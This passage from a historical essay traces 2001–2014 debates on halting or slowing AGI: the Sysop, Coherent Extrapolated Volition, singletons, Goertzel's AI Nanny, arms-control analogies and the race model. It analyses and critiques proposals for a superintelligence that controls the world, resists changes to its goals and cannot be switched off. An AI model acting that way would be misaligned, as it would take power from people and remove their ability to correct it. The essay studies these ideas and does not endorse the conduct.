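They did not repeat the comparison with uranium, examine any existing treaty or estimate how long an imperfect one might last. "Difficult" is also a much weaker word than "impossible", and it applies to Friendly AI at least as well as to a treaty. Yudkowsky's own chapter had called getting the first AI right a technical challenge of extreme difficulty. To justify preferring Friendly AI, the institute needed to compare the two difficulties, but its summary did not include that comparison.

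The same paper offered more hope for limited cooperation. The research programmes it proposed included methods for international cooperation on AI development and for avoiding an arms race that "might be won by the competitor most willing to trade off safety ...". It cited work on arms control by Carl Shulman, one of its co-authors. So the institute did not rule out all agreement between states on AI, and a treaty that only slowed the race would have served one of its stated aims.

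### From "no halt" to "no slowing"

Yudkowsky left open the possibility of slowing AI down. He recommended thinking less about whether to develop a technology and more about the "pragmatically available latitude to accelerate or slow down technologies". He also wrote that the only defence against a hostile AI with overwhelming abilities was not to build it, which he called "excellent advice". His argument about unanimity counts against a permanent halt, but it does not show that a partial agreement would fail to delay AI.

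In another invented example, 200 projects are trying to build AGI, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding in any given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent a year, and the average wait is about 1.6 years. If an agreement stops 180 of the projects and the other 20 ignore it, the chance falls to about 9.5 per cent a year and the average wait rises to about 10.5 years. The agreement fails to halt the work, but it delays AGI by nearly nine years on average.

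Much of this gain disappears if the best projects are the ones that refuse. If the 20 holdouts are five times as likely to succeed as the average project, with a 2.5 per cent chance each a year, the average wait is only about 2.5 years. They might also hire people from the projects that closed. The value of a partial agreement therefore depends on which projects stay outside it, not just on whether any do.

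The institute needed a further argument to rule out slowing AI as well as halting it, and the chapter offers one about cost. Yudkowsky thought a local project was far cheaper than a political movement. But $100 million was more than 150 times what the institute spent in 2010, and nobody knew whether any sum would buy a working theory of Friendliness. Supporters of the local plan also had a reason to want the majoritarian one to succeed, because a group that must finish before 200 careless rivals gains from anything that slows them. The 2001 argument that restrictions would mainly stop careful people could supply the missing case against slowing, but it rested on a guess about who would obey.

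Yudkowsky came closest to discussing a delay in his 2006 draft, where he considered waiting for people with enhanced intelligence to solve the problem. He would have welcomed their arriving in time, but he expected biology to take too long and wrote that it would be difficult to convince him to slow down. He feared that waiting could be fatal if AI was easier to develop than enhanced intelligence. That is a sound reason for a safety project to keep working while others race ahead, but not a reason against slowing the others, which would have given the enhanced researchers longer to appear.

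One participant in the 2025 discussion of Dai's post thought, as Yudkowsky had, that superintelligence required ideas more than computing power. He also expected that somebody would eventually build it, but still wrote that people "can and should try to delay the inevitable".

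## Letting an AI enforce the restraint (2001–2012)

Several writers who thought people could never enforce a worldwide ban believed that a sufficiently powerful AI could. Such an AI might stop anyone from building a hostile rival or releasing a lethal replicator. Between 2001 and 2012, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Ben Goertzel each described such an arrangement, but they differed on how powerful the AI should be and how long it should stay in charge.

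### The Sysop

*Creating Friendly AI*, which judged relinquishment nearly impossible, also described a machine that could enforce it. Yudkowsky hoped that a Friendly AI project would produce a "Transition Guide", an AI far enough beyond human ability to change the world in ways no group of people could. He thought it would probably turn itself into the Sysop, a single operating system underlying everything in the solar system.

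Yudkowsky explained why using Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in independent communities called polises. He argued that if attack is stronger than defence in such a world, one aggressive superintelligence can destroy everyone who is not already behind impregnable defences, and with enough AIs, an aggressive one will eventually appear. If defence is stronger, the rulers of a polis could create and torture trillions of conscious beings without anyone outside being able to stop them. He called this the "hell polis" problem. A single system beneath all the communities would deal with both dangers.

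Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to interfere very little. People could do whatever they liked with the matter they controlled, but if they tried, for example, to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house, they would get an "illegal operation" error. Everyone alive would receive an equal share of the solar system and could choose between living as software and staying on Earth. The Sysop would also watch Earth, in case someone there built an AI to torment it.

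He knew that people distrust concentrated power. Humans abuse power, he argued, because evolution rewarded their ancestors for doing so, and a designed mind need not share the tendency. He therefore saw no good reason for a Friendly AI not to acquire as much power as possible as fast as possible, provided that power corrupts only humans. He also wanted the AI rather than its programmers to decide whether the world should have a Sysop. If it found that "No one entity can be trusted with power", it would set up several independent civilisations instead. This plan lets the AI decide whether it can be trusted, which is reassuring only if its goals are already right.

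### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

An AI with that much power needs a standard for using it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that it should act on what humanity would want under better conditions. His simplest example was Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky would say his *volition* is for box B. The AI would make the same kind of correction for everyone, working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes agreed and leave the options open where they diverged.

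Yudkowsky first wrote that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, a rule well suited to restraint. Two days later he decided that such rules probably belonged to a later stage, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could accept or reject. He left both the rule and the correction in the text. He saw the arrangement as a "breathing space to grow up", which need not last forever.

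The proposal was also meant to give people less reason to fight over the first AI. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were careful enough to fear getting their AI's goals wrong, and asked what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building one. They would tell him to consult an improved version of everyone's opinions instead of trusting his present ones, and by the same reasoning they should do so too. Rival projects that all followed this advice might have nothing to fight over, though he said he didn't know. The argument applies only to projects this morally cautious, and he knew of at most one.

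Christian Rovner questioned Yudkowsky about the proposal, worried that it allowed the AI to coerce individuals. Yudkowsky conceded that if the extrapolated wishes of 80 per cent of humanity formed a selfish bloc, they might disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the AI, because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong and thought that dictating them would amount to taking over the world.

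He proposed a possible safeguard, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could abandon the AI, but they could not adjust it until they liked the result. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. Once they had set the AI irrevocably in motion, they would no longer be able to switch it off.

### Bostrom's singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gave a general name to arrangements like the Sysop. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxation. Bostrom had been discussing the idea on a mailing list since the late 1990s. Yudkowsky believed then that the world after the Singularity could take care of itself, but Bostrom thought several outcomes were possible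 and that human choices beforehand might decide between them.

A friendly superintelligence would be a singleton if nothing could challenge it, as would a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. Any of these could solve problems that a divided world might not, such as dangerous arms races. Bostrom suggested that people might hardly notice a superintelligent singleton, because it could enforce only a few background conditions. He thought a singleton of some kind would probably form eventually, since political units had grown from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international organisations.

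Yudkowsky had objected to Joy that there was no "we" that could relinquish AI. A singleton would be that "we", and a political one could in principle exist before anyone built AGI. Bostrom noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations had grown out of world wars, and that another catastrophe might hasten a further step toward a singleton. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection might also help. But he warned that trying to create a singleton by force could be harmful and dangerous in a world with several strong powers. He did not say whether a political singleton or a superintelligent one should come first.

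He worried most that a singleton might turn out badly. When a single state fails, rivals can overtake or invade it, some of its people can leave, and better-run countries give reformers an example to follow. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with surveillance and mind control it might last forever.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel produced the most detailed plan, though he wrote that a large part of his personality rebelled against it. His *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) proposed a powerful but limited AGI that would control dangerous technologies while people worked out how to bring about a good Singularity. His academic paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considered a nanny designed to prevent the Singularity forever.

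The 2011 essay specified an AGI with:

- general intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes;
- connections to powerful surveillance systems across the world, both online and in physical places;
- control of a huge number of robots, and links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automated systems in homes and other buildings;
- an explicit set of goals, and a method of choosing the actions that it calculates will best achieve them.

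Its programmers would give it these goals and restrictions:

- a strong inhibition against changing its programmed goals;
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own general intelligence;
- a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods such as food, water and housing;
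- a duty to prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to do its other work;
- a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- a duty to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it may be misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel called his description of the AI Nanny a simplified sketch and expected a real system to differ. He chose the name because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

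His argument began with the familiar claim that nobody could practicably halt technology. If the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he expected China and Russia to see a fantastic opportunity. He also expected that small groups would need less money and skill to do more damage, and that human regulators would find it harder to watch them. He doubted that even Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment could work without an AI to enforce it. He believed that an AI nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably start a good Singularity. He wanted the nanny to be temporary because he thought permanent or very long limits on new technology were undesirable.

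The handover is a weak point in the design. The specification sets a deadline and requires the successor to be more intelligent, but doesn't require it to be safe. Goertzel suggested that if people had still not solved the hard problems after 200 years, they could launch the nanny again, perhaps with a better condition for giving up control. But a nanny that strongly resists changes to its goals would resist a new condition, so its designers would have to provide for an extension at the start. Goertzel answered only "Oops" to the objection that someone might spot a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

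### Whether a nanny would be easier to build

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute disputed the claim that a nanny AI would be easier to build than Friendly AI. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, they argued in a 2012 paper that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI.

Goertzel had already heard a stronger version of this objection, that a nanny would be even harder to build than a self-improving Friendly AI, and called it "wholly implausible". He thought preserving an AI's goals through radical self-improvement raised very thorny philosophical and technical problems. In his view, a nanny that changed itself only slowly would avoid many of them, though building it would still be a very large and difficult engineering project.

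The nanny would still need the right goals. It would have to decide when a death is involuntary, which technologies threaten its work, and what a majority would oppose if people knew about it. Goertzel admitted that specifying its goals precisely was "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He relied on its open-mindedness to correct mistakes, but conceded that it might also misinterpret the instruction to be open-minded.

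In 2004, Yudkowsky had taken the opposite view of which problem was harder. He thought that preserving a well-specified goal while an AI modified itself was relatively straightforward in theory, and that the hard part was designing a framework for the goal that would not automatically lead the AI to wipe out humanity. If he was right, slowing the nanny's growth would remove only the easier problem.

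How much easier a nanny needs to be can be put in a formula. Let *n* be the chance that a nanny turns out safe, *f* the chance that a Friendly superintelligence built without one does, and *g* the chance that a superintelligence does after two centuries of research under a nanny. Building the nanny first improves the odds when

*n* × *g* > *f*.

Suppose *f* is 20 per cent and *g* is 80 per cent. The nanny is worthwhile if its chance of being safe is above 25 per cent. If that chance is also 20 per cent, the two steps together succeed only 16 per cent of the time, which is worse than attempting Friendly AI directly. A nanny as hard to make safe as Friendly AI can never improve the odds, because *g* cannot exceed 100 per cent. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore needed to show only that a nanny was nearly as hard to build as Friendly AI, not that it was harder.

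A later paper, *First human upload as AI Nanny*, accepted that Goertzel's version would be superintelligent and difficult to control. It proposed using a human mind copied into a computer, which would differ less from the people it governed and so might have values that were easier to understand. But somebody would have to develop the copying technology before anyone else built AGI. Goertzel's plan has a similar timing problem. He thought people could build a nanny in a couple of decades if they really tried, but a reader of his essay replied that others would be building their own AGIs in the meantime.

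### Tyranny and consent

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, contributed a chapter on totalitarianism to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 book in which Yudkowsky compared AI with uranium. Caplan quoted the chapter on the economics website Econlib (2008). He gave a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He feared that exaggerated worries about doomsday would lead people to create a world government, and that unification might be a greater threat than the dangers it was meant to prevent.

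In an earlier Econlib post (2005), Caplan argued that totalitarian states depend on finding suitable successors, and that contact with freer countries demoralises the candidates. He concluded that the great dangers were any technology that helped solve the succession problem and any movement towards world government. He was writing about human governments, but his argument applies more strongly to an AI that ruled the world, because it would not grow old and would have no freer neighbours.

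Goertzel answered the fear of an AI dictator by arguing that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, much as Yudkowsky had argued about the Sysop. This does not address Caplan's or Bostrom's concern, because even an uncorrupted AI could enforce a mistaken goal for centuries with nobody able to remove it. Nor does it rule out the danger that the nanny's makers might secretly program it to obey them. Goertzel replied that they would have good reason not to, because anyone who suspected a secret password might capture and torture them for it. He added that open, international and democratic development would make such secret programming less likely.

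How much risk of tyranny is acceptable depends on the size of the danger an enforcer would prevent. After reading the whole book, Caplan wrote that only nuclear war gave him pause, and he doubted that AI or nanotechnology threatened his life more than air travel did. Someone who shared Bostrom's estimate of at least a 25 per cent chance of existential disaster could accept a considerable risk of tyranny for protection. But Caplan's 5 per cent estimate for permanent tyranny applied to the world as he expected it to develop, and deliberately building a worldwide enforcer would presumably make that outcome more likely.

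Many people would refuse to live under such a system. Goertzel agreed that the nanny was "odious", but said the same of government, which he also thought necessary. He said someone might install it without asking everybody's permission, or the most powerful governments might cooperate far more closely than they did in 2011. His rule about majorities would offer people some protection once the nanny was running, but not from the decision to switch it on. If a strong majority opposed worldwide surveillance, the nanny could hardly do its job, whereas a minority of 40 per cent would have to put up with it.

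### Restraint after the first superhuman AI

Yudkowsky and Goertzel rejected Joy's method but accepted much of his aim. Both wanted something to stop people everywhere from building dangerous technology. In their plans the restraint begins only after somebody has built an AI more capable than people, so it cannot protect anyone from that first AI. Yudkowsky thought building that AI was the step that would decide whether humanity survived. Goertzel considered a mildly superhuman AI much less dangerous than a vastly superhuman one, so in his view the nanny would arrive before the worst danger. If Muehlhauser and Salamon were right, his restraint would also come too late.

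This order makes sense only if a careful group finishes before the careless ones, its AI can stop every later project (the first-mover effect described earlier), and trying to delay AGI beforehand would not help. The third condition is easy to overlook. People who delay AGI can still build the enforcer afterwards, and if it works equally well then, its advantages are not a reason to build it sooner. The choice then depends on whether delay makes the first AI more likely to be trustworthy.

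Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first AI has a 30 per cent chance of being trustworthy if nobody tries to delay it. A successful delay raises this to 50 per cent, and a failed attempt, which drives careful researchers out, lowers it to 20 per cent. If *h* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, trying is better when

0.5 × *h* + 0.2 × (1 − *h*) > 0.3,

so *h* has to be above one in three. If other technologies would cause a 5 per cent risk of extinction during a successful delay, it has to be above about 36 per cent. If a failed attempt would do little harm and leave the first AI with a 28 per cent chance, and the other technologies are ignored, anything above about 9 per cent is enough. The case for letting an AI do the enforcing therefore still depends on Yudkowsky's claim of 2001 that failed restrictions make AI much more dangerous.

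To install Goertzel's nanny together, governments would have to agree on worldwide surveillance and on blocking other people's research, which is much of what a treaty against AGI would require. They would also have to agree on the goals of a machine that would govern them for up to two centuries. Goertzel expected such cooperation to come much more easily once world leaders understood the dangers. If he was right, the same leaders might be able to agree on a delay, and there would be much less reason to believe his first premise, that nobody could practicably halt the technology.

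## The nuclear comparison and a model of an AI race (2009–2013)

Goertzel expected world leaders to cooperate once they understood the dangers of AI, but he did not examine how a treaty might work. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, examined this question in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009), a paper for a conference on computing and philosophy in Barcelona. Some writers wanted regulation to slow AI and leave more time to make it safe, and supporters of the Singularity replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt. Opponents of a ban had often pointed to nuclear weapons, as Max More did in 2000 when he argued that the world had failed to stop even these from spreading. Shulman discussed how AI differs from nuclear weapons and how far the comparison held.

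Some of the differences could make control easier. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reports Shulman's argument that AGI would upset the balance of power more than any earlier technology, which might lead governments to cooperate more than usual. The paper contrasts this with an argument by Mark Gubrud, who thought automation could make countries more self-reliant and so less interested in cooperating.

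### A small lead and a dangerous laboratory

Shulman and Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who later worked at FHI, developed the comparison in an extended abstract of 2011. They argued that an AI race might have only one winner, because of the speed of research. A government might run an AI version of the Manhattan Project to gain a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, and then start an intelligence explosion. If that made its research 100 times as fast (an invented figure), a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. A lead of many technological generations might let the government safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals, though a lead of one generation probably would not. Shulman and Armstrong did not expect drones to upset the balance between the main military powers, because a country that lagged slightly could still deter an attack with older weapons, including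 nuclear ones.

The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so leads of several years are possible even when other countries know what they are trying to build. The Soviet Union caught up in four years with the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project, and Britain had taken part in the project. Theft could make a long lead in AI harder to keep than these dates suggest. A country with stolen plans for a bomb still has to produce the uranium or plutonium, whereas a country that steals a finished AI program may need only computers to run it.

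Shulman and Armstrong also thought that AI would be dangerous to develop, whereas nuclear weapons are dangerous mostly when used. The Manhattan Project's physicists had judged it extremely improbable that a test would ignite the atmosphere, and a more formal analysis followed only in 1946, after the bomb had been tested. Because they thought the risk was so small, the episode is weak evidence of whether leaders would give up or delay a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk of catastrophe, a choice they might face with AI.

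Shulman and Armstrong thought that a careful, centralised effort with plenty of time could very probably avoid an AI catastrophe by relinquishing the most dangerous lines of development in favour of safer ones, much as Kurzweil had proposed for nanotechnology. But competitors in a race might not have the time. An accident would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of finishing first would go mainly to the winner, so each competitor would have a reason to take more risk than was good for the world. For example, more computing power would allow AIs to work much faster or in many more copies, which would speed up research but make it impossible for people to supervise the AIs in detail. Shulman and Armstrong expected the powers that were most optimistic or careless about the danger to be the most likely to take the lead.

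### Why states would gain more from AI control and find it harder

Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but that AI controls would be harder to arrange. One more nuclear power is a limited threat, because deterrence has been stable and the existing powers protect their allies. As soon as somebody built an AI capable of an intelligence explosion, it would endanger every state, either through an accident or through the power it gave its owner.

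Shulman and Armstrong saw the benefits of AI as the first obstacle, since it would be very hard politically to restrict a technology with enormous economic and humanitarian value over a distant and unfamiliar danger. An outright ban would seem to need strong evidence of a very high risk in the near future. They saw more promise in agreements that let development continue under tighter control, with more rigorous safety measures and a share of the benefits for every power. Yudkowsky had called a halt impossible, whereas Shulman and Armstrong described evidence that might make one politically possible, although they did not say how likely such evidence was to appear in time.

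Verification was another obstacle. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), non-proliferation treaties commit all but ten states to not acquiring nuclear weapons, and states must declare how much nuclear material they hold and where. These declarations give inspectors physical quantities to check. Remote sensors can help verify treaties on nuclear tests, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would add on-site inspections of suspicious events if it came into force. Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research needed only skilled people and computing hardware, similar to what Yudkowsky had said about its raw materials. They expected a treaty to require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout every participating country.

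Late detection would also matter more. If a country secretly builds a nuclear weapon, other countries can still impose sanctions on it, but a country that has secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be able to withstand them, so inspectors would have to find the project before it succeeded. Mark Daley, who reviewed the lessons of arms control for AI in War on the Rocks in August 2026, also asked whether inspectors would detect a breach soon enough to be useful. He added that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

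The problem of detection may have been smaller than Shulman and Armstrong feared. Sotala and Yampolskiy observed that cutting-edge research usually needs large investments, which less elaborate surveillance might notice. Their argument has since become stronger. In September 2024, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compared advanced AI chips with enriched nuclear fuel, because few actors have enough of them to build an advanced model. It put the combined share of the United States and China at more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power. According to the article, however, states can distinguish civil from military nuclear programmes fairly sharply, but nothing comparable separates peaceful from military AI. Inspectors might therefore find a large AI project more easily than people expected in 2011 and still disagree about whether a treaty allowed it.

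### Using early AI to check on other AI

Shulman thought AI itself might make a treaty easier to enforce. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe his proposal, narrow AI systems and early AGIs could analyse information from mass surveillance and wiretapping to check that nobody was developing more advanced designs. In separate work, Shulman also suggested that machine intelligences could serve as treaty inspectors. A state could give such an inspector unlimited access to its secrets if the inspector could communicate only information about violations.

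This would address the fear of exposing commercial and military secrets, which had helped defeat inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. But each side would have to trust that the inspector could not leak anything else and that nobody had taught it to overlook violations. Writing software that rival governments could all examine and trust might be as difficult as negotiating access for human inspectors.

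In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong described a more forceful version. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers might use them to enforce safety rules on everyone else, and the world could then "go slow" on the later steps. Like Goertzel's nanny, this arrangement cannot protect anyone from the AI that makes it possible. Surveillance by narrow AI largely avoids that problem, because governments could use it before anyone built an AGI.

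### The race model

The 2011 abstract also announced a mathematical model of a risky AI race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several competing teams, any of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. It assumes that the first AI would be so powerful that only the winner's level of safety matters. This assumption is a version of Yudkowsky's first-mover effect.

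The model has these quantities:

- *Capability*, *c*, is a team's ability to build AI. Each team's capability is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
- *Safety*, *s*, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety.
- *Enmity*, *e*, is how much a team minds losing to another. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

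The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. When *μ* is large, capability decides most races, because differences in capability are large compared with what a team can gain by dropping its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

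The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability just below *s* − Δ, which is therefore the value of overtaking. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower values that outcome at *s* × (1 − *e*). It prefers to stay behind as long as

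*s* × (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ ÷ *e*).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. They suggest that real teams might reach an equilibrium by cutting safety a little at a time in response to each other. If both teams begin with full precautions, they stop cutting when the leader's safety has fallen to the level the formula gives.

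With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The follower gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind. To overtake, it would have to cut its safety below 0.2, so it would get slightly less than 0.2. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The follower then gets nothing from the leader's success, so it will accept almost any risk to win. The leader finishes first in both cases, but the presence of a determined rival is enough to make it dangerous.

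With the same figures, both teams would be better off if they agreed to full safety and kept the agreement. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the follower could cheat by cutting its safety to just below 0.8, win the race and get almost 0.8, so the agreement would need verification. When enmity is 1, the follower gets nothing with or without an agreement, so it has no reason to sign. The leader would first have to offer it something, such as the share of the benefits that Shulman and Armstrong had proposed in 2011.

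### The number of teams, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the real state of AI research, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. In the second, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third, every team knows everyone's.

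The case with no information takes only a few steps. All *n* teams choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1 ÷ *n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε* ÷ *μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so it gains *ε* × *s* × *e* ÷ *μ*. It also runs an extra risk of *ε* when it would have won anyway, which costs *ε* ÷ *n*. The gain and the cost balance when

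*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, *μ* at 1 and enmity at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5.

The formulas for all three conditions give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
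| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, lower enmity always makes the outcome safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, so Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge. But more teams can reduce the risk when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is about 4.7 per cent for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five. Only weak teams take risks then, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

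The most surprising result is that the danger is lowest when nobody knows anyone's capability. Once teams know where they stand, a weak team has a reason to gamble, and a leader with a close rival has a reason to cut its safety. Knowing everyone's capability is not always worse than knowing only one's own, as the rows with an enmity of 0.5 show. Armstrong and colleagues called this an example of an information hazard, which Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2009) had defined as a risk that arises when people spread true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it.

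This complicates arms control, which depends on inspection. Inspectors who check a rival's precautions may also learn how close it is to finishing, and if the agreement then collapses, the race could be more dangerous than if there had been no inspection. But Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can interfere with building trust and so make agreements harder to reach. An inspector that reported only violations, as Shulman had suggested, would ease this conflict.

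They mostly advised nations and groups to cooperate by building trust, sharing discoveries, forming joint projects or agreeing on common aims. Teams that coordinated in this way might also agree to depart from the Nash equilibrium when a race was especially dangerous. They suggested favouring technical approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks, since they thought people could otherwise do little to change how much ability mattered.

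### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues listed several refinements they had not made to their model. A refined model could let teams have uncertain information about each other, feel different levels of enmity towards different rivals, or be unsure how safe their own precautions were. It could also show the race unfolding over time instead of going straight to its end. Their model also excludes teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

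In a 2017 discussion with Armstrong on the forum LessWrong, titled *ai arms race*, readers suggested adding a government regulator to the model. In the model, every precaution slows a team down, but one reader pointed out that some safety work might make an AI more effective in the real world, which would give teams a reason to do it even in a race.

All the teams in the model also know the true chance of disaster. Shulman and Armstrong had worried in 2011 that the most optimistic competitors would take the lead. A team that underestimates the danger would cut its safety further than the formula predicts. People outside the teams cannot influence the result, though a disaster would kill them too.

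The model's most important omissions for the question of a halt are the option to stop and the main reason for wanting a delay, which is that researchers could use the time to learn how to build a safe AI. In the model, an agreement that slowed two teams by the same amount would leave the gap between them unchanged, and so would not affect the risk.

In the model, a restriction that affects teams unequally can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on which team it slows. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, a rule that held back the leader by 0.1 would halve its lead and raise the risk from 60 to 80 per cent. A rule that held back the follower by 0.1 would lower the risk to 40 per cent. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's 2001 warning about bans that only careful people obey, provided the careful people are ahead. If the careless are behind and a rule does slow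 them, the same formula implies that the rule reduces the risk.

### Tomasik's case for international cooperation

In December 2013, Brian Tomasik of the Foundational Research Institute, a group concerned with reducing suffering in the long-term future, wrote in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013) that governments were fairly likely to build AGI first. He did not expect the militaries of powerful countries to leave such a technology in private hands indefinitely. He thought the American military would eventually confiscate the work of a company such as Google or Facebook, unless the military was already secretly ahead. Private developers might still build it first if the breakthrough came unexpectedly, if they stayed hidden long enough, or if they moved to a country where nobody could take them over.

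Tomasik thought hostility between countries would make governments more likely to misjudge the danger of AI or use it for totalitarian purposes. He wanted research on how to avert a race, drawing on the Cold War and on efforts to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. His suggestions included better verification, stronger international institutions, more trade, and study of the causes of arms races. He also hoped that moral tolerance would weaken nationalism. He wrote that there would be no point in having the race if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which of their governments won. In the race model, enmity would then be zero and every team would choose full safety.

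Tomasik worried that talking about a race might start one. A friend had pointed out that governments would begin earlier if they took the idea seriously. Readers of LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky founded, had raised the same fear in 2010 while discussing the post *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?*. After someone recommended Shulman's arms-control paper, the poster asked whether anyone was working on a protocol for international regulation. One reader replied that a race to the bottom was inevitable and attempts to prevent it largely misguided. Another thought that the harder people pressed leaders for rules against AI, the more those leaders would want to build it. This reader said a leader might respond by making treaties with an enemy, or by adding a trillion dollars or two to the National Security Agency's budget.

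There was a little evidence for this fear. Tomasik quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to create it first. Vinge had made the same argument in 1993, but now people in the armed forces were making it. Still, a conversation at a military academy is weak evidence of what a government would do.

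Tomasik still thought it was probably right to discuss the subject openly. The idea of extremely powerful AI was already familiar from films, so nobody could keep it from governments. Officials also had to understand a technology before they could design ways to verify limits on it. He argued that they were more likely to cooperate if they considered the problem decades before strong AI was feasible, when a country would lose little by waiting for negotiations to work. He added that a race between governments could be better than one among a dozen private developers, who might be unable to coordinate. Governments that recognised the danger might also be able to impose moratoria on private development.

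Tomasik acknowledged that arms control had a poor record. He quoted the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had stopped the United States from pursuing a change in military technology that it wanted and could achieve at the time. Limits on the number of warheads per missile had possibly restrained the Soviet Union. Greenwood later regarded the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as arguably more significant, but it ended one use of a known technology and did not stop technical development. Tomasik also listed successful bans on classes of weapons, including biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers.

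Greenwood's finding suggests that states seldom give up weapons they still want. Shulman and Armstrong had argued that a state would have its own reasons not to want uncontrolled AI, since an accident could destroy the country that built it. Their argument makes the finding less discouraging for AI, but restraint would still depend on whether leaders believed in the danger strongly enough and early enough, and the history of nuclear treaties cannot settle that.

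Some of the people worried about AGI took coordination seriously, including Shulman and Bostrom, who were at the centre of the community. They mostly wanted agreements on how to develop AI safely and did not plan a campaign for a halt. Tomasik suspected that direct research of the kind MIRI did was worth more than work on international cooperation, which he recommended mainly to donors who did not want to fund MIRI. But he thought that nations would be better off, and that there would be less suffering, if everyone moved more slowly.

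## Hardware overhang as an argument against delay (2008–2014)

Tomasik thought nations would be better off if everyone moved more slowly. In 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg had given a reason to doubt this, which applied even if everyone complied with a halt. If every laboratory stopped work on AGI software for ten years while chip makers carried on, the first AGI would arrive when computers were much cheaper and faster. It could run faster or in more copies from the start, so people would have less time to react, and more groups could afford to run it.

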